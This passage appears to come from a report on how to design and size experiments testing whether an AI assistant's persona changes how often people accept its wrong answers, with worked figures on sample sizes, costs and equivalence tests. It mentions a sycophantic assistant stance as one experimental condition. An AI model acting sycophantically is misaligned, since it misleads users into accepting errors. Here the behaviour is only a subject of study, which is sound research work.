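Testing each person several times reduces the number of people needed, but repeated decisions from one person add less information than the same number from different people, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. If n people are needed when each sees one wrong answer, then n × [1 + (m − 1)r] ÷ m are needed when each sees m wrong answers, where r is the correlation between one person's decisions. With four wrong answers each and a guessed correlation of 0.2, the number per group falls from 1,560 to about 625. Comparing warm with neutral across both stances would then take about 1,250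 people in total.

Showing that manner matters more with one stance than with the other takes far more people. If the neutral manner lowered acceptance by 5 points with a steady assistant and had no effect with a sycophantic one, detecting that contrast would take about 5,000 people, four times as many as the simpler comparison. Kim and colleagues paid $3.75 for a session of eight questions. At twice that fee for 16 questions, participants would cost about $9,400 for the simpler comparison and $37,500 for the contrast. Even the larger sum is small for a company that changes its default persona several times a year.

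If an experiment uses only six questions, as Yazan and colleagues' did, its result may depend on something peculiar to those six, however many people take part. Drawing each person's questions at random from a pool of a hundred would make the result more general.

An experiment that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. With 200 people per group and one decision each, it would miss a true fall in accepted errors from 50% to 45% about five times in six. Even if the observed difference were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 10 points in either direction, so the neutral manner might still prevent a fifth of the accepted errors or add as many.

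In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, doubt phrased impersonally lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 77.6%, which was not a significant difference. Detecting a fall of that size would take about 2,370 independent decisions per group. The experiment had about 830 in one group and 750 in the other, and these were not independent because each person made eight. The result is therefore compatible with no effect and with an effect large enough to matter to a developer.

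Small experiments can also exaggerate the effects they find. With 200 people per group, a difference has to reach about 10 points to count as significant, so the experiment can detect a true effect of 5 points only when chance roughly doubles it. The first significant estimate of a persona's effect is therefore likely to be too high, particularly if journals and companies give more attention to positive results.

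A developer who wants to show that a persona makes no important difference should first decide how large a difference would matter. If the limit is 5 points and the persona truly has no effect, an equivalence test like the one Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used would need about 1,710 people per group, each making one decision. That is slightly more than it takes to detect a 5-point fall. The developer should run the test separately for wrong and right advice, because a persona that made people accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones could leave the total number of accepted answers almost unchanged.
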